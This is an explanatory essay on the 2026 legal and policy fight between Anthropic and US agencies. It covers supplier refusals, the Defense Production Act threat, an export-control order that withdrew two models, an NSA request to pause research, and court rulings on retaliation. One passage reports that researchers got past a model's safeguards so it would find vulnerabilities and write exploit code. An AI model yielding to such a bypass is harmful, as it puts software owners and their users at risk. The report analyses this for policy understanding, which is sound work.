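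Voters can't punish officials for a legal interpretation they have never heard of. When the interpretation is secret and the statute is older than the technology, officials lack, at least for a time, the accountability that justified leaving the decision to them. Thompson proposes new legislation and stronger oversight, and he fears that relying on an unelected executive would lead to something even more despotic. The Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy group hostile to both Anthropic and the department, likewise insists that neither gets to define lawful AI targeting for itself.

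A company is a poor substitute for a court, but legislation takes years, and in the meantime each supplier must decide whether to help. A supplier that declines is only keeping its own product out of the activity, not ruling on what the law permits.

### The case for refusal

Suppliers know things about their products that buyers don't, and Anthropic based its reliability objection to autonomous weapons on such knowledge. Amodei conceded that these weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the department had not accepted his offer to work with it on making them more reliable. But a supplier knows its own model, not the alternatives. Michael asked what a base should do when a swarm of drones arrives faster than people can react. An unreliable model might still do better than a slow human, and Rozenshtein raises the possibility that autonomous weapons could sometimes reduce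 casualties. A supplier that knows its product is unreliable clearly has a duty to warn the customer. Whether it is also justified in prohibiting the use depends on who would be harmed by a mistake, and in war that includes civilians who never agreed to the risk.

People may also decline to take part in what they believe is wrong, even when it is legal. Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group of scholars, argued in a brief that not every legal use of a tool is appropriate. In their tradition, a just act of war requires a human to judge whether the force is proportionate and who is a noncombatant, so using an autonomous weapon could never be just. A corporation has no conscience of its own, but the people who run it and build its products do. In a system of private property, companies also ordinarily choose their customers and terms.

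Michael questioned Anthropic's motives, accusing the company in his memorandum on the designation of using the talks for its own public relations. A reputation for restraint probably is worth money to Anthropic, and its motives were presumably mixed, as most companies' are. But nobody has to prove pure motives before turning down a job. A company's motives affect how far the public should trust its stated reasons, but matter much less to whether it may refuse.

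The most ambitious argument for allowing refusal is that it protects people other than the supplier. Governments have always needed many people to carry out their plans, and some of those people have stalled or refused. If one model can replace thousands of analysts, the supplier may be among the few left who can object, and a state that can force any supplier to comply removes that check too.

Rozenshtein doubts that a supplier's refusal is much of a check on the government. He argues that if Anthropic holds firm, the government will get unconstrained AI from another company, and that only legislation would still apply after a change of supplier. He also considers the check arbitrary. He imagines a new administration in 2029 that asks xAI for help with asylum processing or civil rights enforcement and is refused. People who cheered Anthropic would have to accept xAI's freedom to refuse and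 the new president's freedom to go elsewhere. Thompson doesn't trust Amodei's judgment on national security or AI safety, and he has no vote on whether Amodei keeps his job.

I think these replies refute the idea that companies should be guardians of the constitution, but they are weaker against the modest claim that a refusal creates delay and publicity. Senators were discussing military AI in February partly because one supplier had refused.

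Thompson also makes a harsher argument, based on Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson reasons, no state will tolerate a private company that keeps the final say over its use, and the United States would have to subordinate Anthropic or destroy it. He admits that current models are nowhere near rivalling the US military. He is predicting how states will use their power more than arguing about who is right, and the prediction would apply equally to the suppliers that signed. If the prediction is correct, there should be legislation covering the whole industry.

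### Project Maven

The best-known earlier refusal was Google's. In 2017, the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage, and Google became a contractor. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and the company announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Other contractors continued the work, and the project grew into the Maven Smart System, one of the platforms through which the military now uses commercial models. Google later returned to defence work and was among the eight suppliers that agreed to "lawful operational use" in May 2026.

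Michael saw the episode as a precedent, calling the dispute with Anthropic "a similar moment" and hoping the company would reverse its position as Google had. Maven supports Rozenshtein's view that a single refusal moves the work to another supplier without stopping it. It also shows how easily a company's refusal can lapse when its management changes its mind.

Maven is a weaker precedent for what the department did next. Google finished its contract and left, which is acceptable even under Thayer's argument, and the government replaced the company without declaring it a danger to national security. Anthropic wanted to keep working with the government without giving up its limits, so Maven is little help in deciding whether a supplier may do that.

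### Three thought experiments

Suppose a builder posts a limit of 20 tonnes on a bridge, and the army wants to send 60-tonne tanks across. Posting the limit doesn't put the builder in command of the army, because military engineers can check the figure and a general may order the crossing anyway if the alternative is worse. Suppose instead that the bridge would hold, but the builder forbids tanks because he opposes the war. His knowledge of bridges gives his opinion of the war no special weight. He may decline to build the bridge, but he should say so before the army plans a route over it.

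Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly technical, and a better model could remove it. Its objection to mass surveillance was mostly moral, since much of the danger was that Claude would do the job well. The Catholic scholars also oppose autonomous weapons, but a better model wouldn't change their minds. Any competent engineer can calculate a bridge's load limit, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure a model's reliability in combat, so a supplier could easily present a moral objection as a technical one. A company that claims a technical limit should therefore show its test results and say what result would lift the limit.

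The effect of a refusal depends on how many suppliers the government can choose from. If eight companies sell equally good models and one refuses a use, officials lose a little time and buy from another. If only one company has an adequate model, its refusal comes close to deciding that the government won't pursue that use at all. The democratic objection to refusal is strongest in the second case, but so is the argument for refusal as a check, because only then does a refusal stop anything.

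Until late February, Anthropic was the only frontier company whose models the department could use on classified networks. By May the department had agreements with eight suppliers. A sole supplier's power is a good reason for a legislature to state publicly what that supplier must provide and on what terms, but a much weaker reason for one official to demand everything in a negotiation.

A supplier's refusal can do more harm the later it comes. Imagine two companies that both object to having their models choose targets. One says so before signing, and the army buys its targeting software from another company. The other signs without conditions, then withdraws its consent on the second night of an offensive, when units already rely on the model and people may die if they lose it. If the second company has just discovered that its model mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, it should warn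 the army at once, but the commander, who knows the consequences of stopping, should decide whether to keep using the model.

Officials feared that Anthropic would refuse a use at a late stage. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he needed a partner who wouldn't "wig out in the middle" (Gairola, 2026, *Pentagon Tech Chief Emil Michael Slams Anthropic*). The same fear influenced the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which upheld one of the department's exclusions of Anthropic in September. The majority cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's restrictions covered an ongoing overseas operation, which had left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

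Press accounts of what appears to be the same episode are milder. Fortune (2026) reported that after the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, someone at Anthropic raised the operation with a Palantir executive, who took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concerns to industry partners outside routine technical discussions. AEI, a conservative-leaning think tank, thought public statements about the raid gave the company good reason to ask whether its technology was involved. Asking about an operation afterwards is very different from refusing to support it while it is under way, but a commander who hears about the question may reasonably wonder whether a refusal will follow.

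A company can train a limit into a model and disclose it before the sale, and the user may still run into it during an operation. The important question is then whether the customer knew about the limit and could test for it. The department also had some protection against later changes. According to Senator Kelly's office, Michael told a Senate hearing that the department had stopped all updates from Anthropic after the designation, while Claude remained in use in operations against Iran. Freezing the model prevents new limits but doesn't remove refusals already trained into it.

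### Refusing, replacing and punishing

Much of the public argument conflated three questions that have different answers: whether a company may refuse a use, whether the government may then buy elsewhere, and whether the government may punish the company for refusing.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether a company may refuse. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Rozenshtein accepts that it may set conditions on a sale. They disagree mainly about suppliers already embedded in government operations. The better view is that such a supplier may keep limits it disclosed before signing, provided it doesn't add new ones during operations and helps the customer leave.

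Nobody seriously disputes that the government may buy elsewhere. Amodei called the choice of contractors the department's "prerogative". A group of 149 former judges supporting Anthropic wrote that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", according to KVIA, a Texas television station. Former national security officials wrote in a brief, excerpted by the Society for the Rule of Law, that the company has a right to configure its products and the department has a right to turn them down.

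The agreement does not extend to punishment, and in 2026 two courts applying different statutes reached opposite results on the department's measures. As a matter of principle, a government protects itself when it keeps a restricted product out of its own work, including its contractors' work for it, but punishes the supplier when it interferes with unrelated business. Hegseth did the latter when he announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The trade associations warned that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. Companies that kept selling would also have a reason to keep quiet about what their models can't safely do.

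## Government as sovereign: binding orders and informal requests

The Department of War's "any lawful use" demand was a contract term, and Anthropic could turn it down, though the consequences were severe. Governments can also give orders. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide. The company called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it within hours. In December, news outlets reported that officials had asked AI companies to pause some of their research, apparently without issuing an order.

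### Four things officials can do

An official who wants something from an AI company can ask for it, make it a condition of a contract, order it under a legal power, or penalise the company. A request is any demand that invokes no legal power, however senior the person making it. A contract condition binds the company only if it signs, while an order binds it regardless, because a legislature has attached a penalty to disobedience. A penalty takes away something such as money, a licence or the chance to bid for future work.

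| What officials do | What a refusal costs | Whether a court can review it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Nothing in law, though the company risks ill will and perhaps one of the steps below | Rarely, unless the request amounts to a threat |
| Set a contract condition | The contract | In part. Agencies have wide freedom over what they buy, but bidders can protest unlawful terms and the Constitution rules out some conditions |
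| Order | Fines, and prosecution for deliberate violations | Usually, but Congress has exempted some orders from the ordinary kind of review |
| Penalise | The penalty itself, and more if the company keeps refusing | Usually, because there is a decision to challenge and a measurable loss |

Penalties cause the most confusion because they can follow any of the other three. Fining a company that broke an order is ordinary law enforcement. The supply chain designation was more contentious, since Anthropic had only declined a contract term and nobody had ordered it to do anything.

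Requests are the weakest of the four, but they are the hardest to challenge because a judge normally needs a decision to review. An official who expects to lose in court therefore has a reason to ask rather than order.

### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth's February ultimatum included a threat to use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Its main tool is the priority-rated order, which works as follows:

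1. An agency decides that it needs a product for national defence and puts a priority rating on its order.
2. The supplier must normally accept the order and fill it before unrated ones, even if other customers have to wait. The statute protects the supplier from liability for those delays.
3. Commerce Department rules let the supplier reject the order in a few situations, such as when it doesn't sell the item or the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. The department can override these exceptions.
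4. A supplier that wilfully refuses without a valid ground commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order.

A separate power lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defence.

Presidents have mostly used the act to get more of a product or get it sooner. Trump and Biden both invoked it for COVID-19 supplies, and Biden used it during the 2022 baby formula shortage, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Biden also relied on it in a 2023 executive order that required AI developers to report safety test results to the government. An expert quoted in the article said nobody had ever used the act to make a company supply a product it considered unsafe or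 to dictate a company's terms of service.

It is unsettled whether the act reaches that far. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, distinguishes demands for an existing product on new terms from demands for a new product. If the government wants the same model with fewer contractual restrictions, it can cite the allocation power's broad wording on "conditions". If it wants a model retrained to stop refusing certain tasks, the company can answer that it doesn't sell that product. The analysis concludes that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products.

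Lawyers at Jones Walker treated the threat as an attempt to force a redesign. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) called it probably the most expansive act of government AI regulation in American history. That description fits a demand to retrain the model better than what the department mainly wanted. Anthropic's two restrictions on Claude Gov were purely contractual, so removing them would have changed the terms but not the model. The government's position was stronger on changing the terms than on retraining, although the exception for a supplier's regular terms of sale counts against it.

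No court had to rule on Hegseth's threat. Lawfare reported that by the end of the week he made it, the administration had apparently dropped the idea and chosen to exclude the company instead.

### The June 2026 export-control order

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners doing defensive work. The company released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and had approved the release.

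On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An individual who wilfully breaks export control law can go to prison for up to 20 years.

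Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company disagreed with the decision but would comply. It also repeated the company's view that government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair statutory process.

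Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Before this one, no such letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

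The letter cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence users in listed countries, such as China and Russia. Using that regulation for a worldwide ban was a stretch, since most of the people who lost access had no connection to those countries.

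A more basic problem is that using a model over the internet may not count as exporting it. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered such access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code.

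The government had better arguments for parts of the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework at least "facially plausible". Weights are a fairly clear case of controlled technology, so the department could probably restrict foreign employees who handle them. He also suggested that some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled information. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers, so these arguments support a much narrower order than the one he sent.

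Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. But David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass gave Fable the "operability of a cyber weapon".

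According to Sacks, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and sent the letter only after the company refused. If so, Anthropic treated a request as optional when officials already had an order in mind. But Reuters' source said that officials first contacted the company on the same Friday they sent the letter, which suggests that Anthropic had only a few hours to respond to any request. Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick about this in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same capability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted.

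In July, the Commerce Department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that the law had not required other departments to review it (S&P Global, 2026). He attributed the evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

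On 26 June, the department allowed certain trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presented these promises as a continuation of existing work, but the 18-day shutdown probably made them more generous.

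The order also affected companies that weren't subject to it. They could still decline voluntary requests, but could no longer assume that doing so would have no consequences. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. On 26 June, another developer announced that it was limiting a launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path.

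No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's powers. It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). A longer lawsuit would have faced a serious obstacle, because the U.S. Code exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. In 1991 ACUS, the federal government's advisory body on administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under an older export law with a similar exemption as "final and unreviewable". A company can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it can't challenge a decision merely as unreasonable.

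### The cryptography request

The events of December 2026 are a good test of what happens when officials only ask. That year, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and told the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Google had also disclosed progress, to a lesser extent, and that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and two other federal offices revealed that the discoveries existed and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

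News reports then said that the NSA had asked the companies to pause this research. VandeHei attributed the request to the Trump administration and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed the accounts.

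The companies' joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, mentions neither a request nor a pause, so it is impossible to tell from it whether they paused anything. It defends the research as a way to find weaknesses early enough to fix them, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries. But it also describes "close consultation on what to disclose and when". Both companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security and kept their methods secret. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models helping with new attacks. So they seem to have addressed the officials' worries about theft and publicity while defending their freedom to continue the research.

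The uncertainty is a drawback of informal requests. Lutnick's June letter leaked within four days, and members of Congress could then ask about the statute he had cited and the evidence he had used. Nobody can ask such questions about a request that the agency disputes and the companies don't mention. Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people who knew the details were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy, and risked losing access to further information if they spoke.

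Much of the secrecy was reasonable, since describing a weakness can help an attacker. VandeHei thought the government's approach looked like "smart, proactive thinking". But disclosing whether officials asked for a pause wouldn't require revealing the mathematics.

Other dealings between the government and the companies have been just as private. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were working on undisclosed safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Technology companies were meanwhile proposing ways to keep federal contracts flowing. VandeHei went further, reporting that the administration had "rejected or pulled back" several unreleased models under what resembled "a secret regulatory regime". If that is right, some of the most important decisions about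 AI releases leave no public record of who made them or under what authority.

### When a request becomes a threat

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court said that officials may try to persuade companies of their views but may not threaten legal sanctions to make companies punish or suppress speech on the government's behalf. Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, had urged companies to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, after a school shooting in Florida. The NRA alleged that she also offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that the NRA could pursue its claim.

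Judges consider the official's words and tone, any power the official has over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. No single factor decides the case.

On the public evidence, the cryptography request was persuasion rather than coercion, since nobody has reported a threat. The government did have power over the companies, though, and they had seen it use that power in June. Kessler's remark about "tools" is closer to coercion because it mentions a consequence. But *Vullo* concerns pressure on speech, which includes publishing a paper on cryptography but may not include running a model to search for weaknesses. Courts have not yet said how the ruling applies to AI research.

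The ruling in *NRA v. Vullo* also gives less protection than it seems to. In 2025, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. And in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people who blamed government pressure for the removal of their social media posts lacked standing to sue, because they hadn't shown that the pressure caused the removals. Customers who lose access to a model after a private conversation between officials and its developer would have the same difficulty. A company can make later review easier by asking officials to put the request in writing and identify the legal power, if any, that supports it.

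### Conflicting instructions from different governments

Companies that sell to several governments can receive conflicting instructions, and they will usually obey the government that can hurt them most. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, yet Lutnick's letter cut off British officials along with everyone else abroad. Anthropic had obligations to its foreign customers, but its headquarters and most of its assets are in the United States, and its executives could have gone to prison there.

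If one country bans a use that another permits, a company can follow the stricter rule everywhere or offer different versions. The conflict is more serious when one government requires what another forbids. For example, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American provider holds abroad, while European data protection law restricts handing over personal data in response to a foreign order without an international agreement. A company subject to both may have to ask an American court to modify the demand, or break one of the two laws.

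An informal request can leave a company in a worse position than an order. Suppose the US government asks a developer to keep quiet about a security flaw that the developer's contract with a European ministry requires it to report promptly. A binding order might excuse the breach, because many contracts release a party whose government has made performance illegal, but a request would not, since the developer could have refused.

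A foreign government might try to protect itself by running the model on its own computers, where the developer can't switch it off. But it would need the model's weights, and American export law covers sending weights abroad more clearly than it covers other transfers. The protection therefore works only if the transfer happens before Washington objects, and the foreign government would probably still need American permission for the next version.

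### Why a European dispute might look different

European Union procurement law would have changed the February dispute. A public buyer must treat bidders equally and set out its contract conditions when it invites bids. To change the contract substantially later, it generally has to hold a new competition. A ministry that had accepted a supplier's limits on use, as the Pentagon did in 2025, could not easily demand their removal halfway through the contract. It would have to put a term allowing any lawful use into a new tender, where every supplier could see it and decide whether to bid.

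Exclusion also works differently under European directives, which list the grounds for excluding a bidder, require the decision to be proportionate, and in most cases let the bidder show that it has fixed the problem. A supplier can challenge the decision before an independent review body. The dispute would then probably focus more on whether the supplier was unreliable and whether exclusion was excessive than on a minister's motives.

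These protections are weaker for defence, where most of the American conflict took place. The EU's defence procurement directive lets a buyer exclude a supplier it considers a security risk, even on secret evidence, and the EU treaties let member states set aside the procurement rules to protect essential security interests. The EU's Court of Justice reads that exception narrowly and expects the state to justify using it, so a ministry could not simply cite "national security".

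After June 2026, a European ministry may worry less about an American supplier's usage policy than about the American government. Under the defence directive, it could ask whether a model that Washington can switch off with a letter is reliable enough to buy. Even a supplier with an excellent record might be unable to reassure the ministry, because Washington would decide whether to switch the model off.

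## Courts: what judges decided in Anthropic's cases against the Department of War

Anthropic refused the department's terms in February 2026, which led to lawsuits in two federal courts. One court ruled in August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The other ruled in September that the department had lawfully excluded Anthropic as a supplier for refusing a term the department considered essential. The courts applied different statutes but relied on much of the same evidence, and they disagreed about why the department had acted.

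### The measures of 27 February to 6 March

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, before Hegseth's 5 p.m. deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social. He directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Department of War, six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime.

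A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced that, effective immediately, nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Lawyers call this a secondary boycott, because it puts pressure on a company through its trading partners. Read literally, the announcement barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. Hegseth called the decision final, although the department had not yet begun the formal designation process.

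The General Services Administration complied the same day by suspending Claude on its AI platform, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration later issued stop-work orders.

On 2 March, Emil Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, approved a four-page memorandum calling the company a "hostile party" that might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The department's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The district court dated this order 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a guide to the appeal ruling, gives 6 March. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it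 did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

### Why there were two cases

Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Under one of them, only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review exclusions, so Anthropic had to challenge that designation there. It challenged everything else in a district court in San Francisco and filed both cases on 9 March.

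| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on attacks through the military's technology suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
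| Steps before exclusion | Consultation, a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress | Similar findings, plus notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which an agency may postpone for an urgent national security interest |
| Where a supplier can challenge it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

The older statute is narrower. It covers sensitive systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces, and does not allow the secretary to shut a company out of other agencies or make contractors drop it altogether. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The 2018 law lists more harmful acts and does not require an adversary. These differences in wording explain part of the split between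 the courts, but the constitutional questions were nearly the same in both courts.

### The retaliation ruling

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction blocking the measures challenged in her court. On 27 August, she decided the case without a trial because the parties did not dispute the facts that mattered.

Her main finding concerned the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

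The government's lawyers argued that the case involved only a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin rejected this, holding that a contract negotiation can raise questions of great public importance and that Anthropic had been discussing the proper limits on the government's use of AI. The government did not contest the deterrent effect.

Lin relied largely on the officials' own words to judge their motive. Hegseth had condemned the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memorandum, which was meant to assess a security risk, said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials rarely put such a reason in writing, and Lin treated it as direct evidence of motive.

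The government replied that it would also have designated a supplier that refused the term quietly. Lin gave two reasons for disbelieving this. The first was that government lawyers had said the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter future models, whatever rights the contract gave the department. Lin concluded that Anthropic would have been designated even if it had accepted the terms. This inference is weak because Hegseth had threatened in his February ultimatum to designate Anthropic if it refused the term, which suggests that it could have avoided designation by agreeing. The lawyers' argument, made months later, is little evidence of what he would have done.

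Her second reason, the department's conduct before and after the designation, is stronger. By Lin's count, the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department had vetted the company and praised its product. Nobody at the department recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute had become public. On the morning of 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft and wrote "I think we are very close here". An official who thought Anthropic might sabotage its models is unlikely to have been so close to signing with it. Lin concluded that the government had been negotiating with Anthropic in private while punishing it in public.

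### How freely a contractor may criticise its customer

As a fallback, the government argued that a contractor has less freedom to criticise it than an ordinary citizen has. This argument comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board dismissed a teacher for writing to a newspaper about how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher, but it also said that courts should weigh a public employee's interest in speaking on public matters against the employer's interest in running an efficient service.

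The Court extended this balancing to contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and persistently criticized its governing board, which ended his contract. The Court held that the First Amendment protected him from retaliation, but that courts must also weigh the county's interests as a customer. On the same day, it ruled for a towing company whose owner said a city had stopped using it because he had supported the mayor's opponent.

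Lin held that the *Pickering* test did not apply to Anthropic's case. The test gives the government some leeway when it acts as an employer or customer, for instance by ending a contract or declining to award one. But the government uses sovereign power when it permanently bars a company from all federal work, orders private firms to stop trading with the company, or makes a public example of it to influence others. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that *Pickering* does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending contracts.

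Lin added that Anthropic would have won under *Pickering* anyway. The department said it could no longer trust Anthropic not to tamper with its models. Lin accepted that national security is a weighty interest but found the measures far too broad to serve it. Banning Claude at agencies with no security role does not protect a weapons system. Officials had also considered using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and by April they were discussing collaboration on its Mythos model.

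She distinguished a case from earlier in 2026 in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, upheld an executive order despite hostile remarks in the talking points issued with it. That order itself contained no retaliatory language and had a legitimate basis in national security, whereas in Anthropic's case the hostility was in the directives themselves.

Lin's ruling leaves open whether the department could have merely cancelled Anthropic's contract on the grounds that public attacks by the company's chief executive had made cooperation impossible. *Pickering* would apply in that case, and the department might win if it could show real disruption. But Lin did not think national security could justify retaliation based only on a claimed lack of trust. She had asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First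 Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

### Notice, sabotage and the orders Lin made

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair procedure. Damage to a reputation does not normally trigger this guarantee by itself, but it does when combined with the loss of a legal right. In 1971 the Supreme Court applied this principle to a Wisconsin law under which officials posted the names of heavy drinkers in shops, which then could not sell them alcohol. Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work, and it estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

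In an emergency, officials can act first and hear objections afterwards, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. Judge Lin saw no emergency here, because Anthropic could not deliver a new version of Claude without the department's approval.

A hearing might also have corrected a serious mistake. Michael's main warning was that Anthropic would switch off or alter Claude during an operation, which it has no means of doing. He repeated the claim in a declaration on 17 March but left it out of his next one a week later. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing only that a future version of Claude might contain hidden flaws. Lin found that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" AI.

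Lin read the statute, section 3252, as a law about covert acts by adversaries, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on its contract terms. She held that a supplier does not become a potential saboteur by asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly. The department had also not followed the required procedure. Hegseth told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable but did not discuss any. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence but came from Michael, the official negotiating with the company. He completed it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result. Lin found that these facts, along with the changing justifications, pointed to pretext.

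The secondary boycott was the easiest issue, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Its lawyers asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. But they had declined to agree to an order blocking the ban, and law firms had already warned clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

Anthropic lost some of its claims. Lin rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company cited a few procurement statutes in passing and did not show that he lacked the authority. Five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, defeated a claim of unauthorised sanctions because the record did not show that they had made a final decision to drop Claude. Several other agencies won on every claim because they had done nothing to carry out the directive. Lin did not decide whether the measures also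 discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, since she had already found retaliation.

The judge held that Anthropic was entitled to have the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's directive set aside, and to a permanent injunction stopping the agencies involved from carrying out the measures. The injunction was needed because agencies might have kept following the president's directive even after the designation was set aside. She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause, noting that it had complied with her earlier injunction for five months without identifying any harm. Neither injunction required the department to buy from Anthropic or prevented it from lawfully ending its contracts with the company.

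### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

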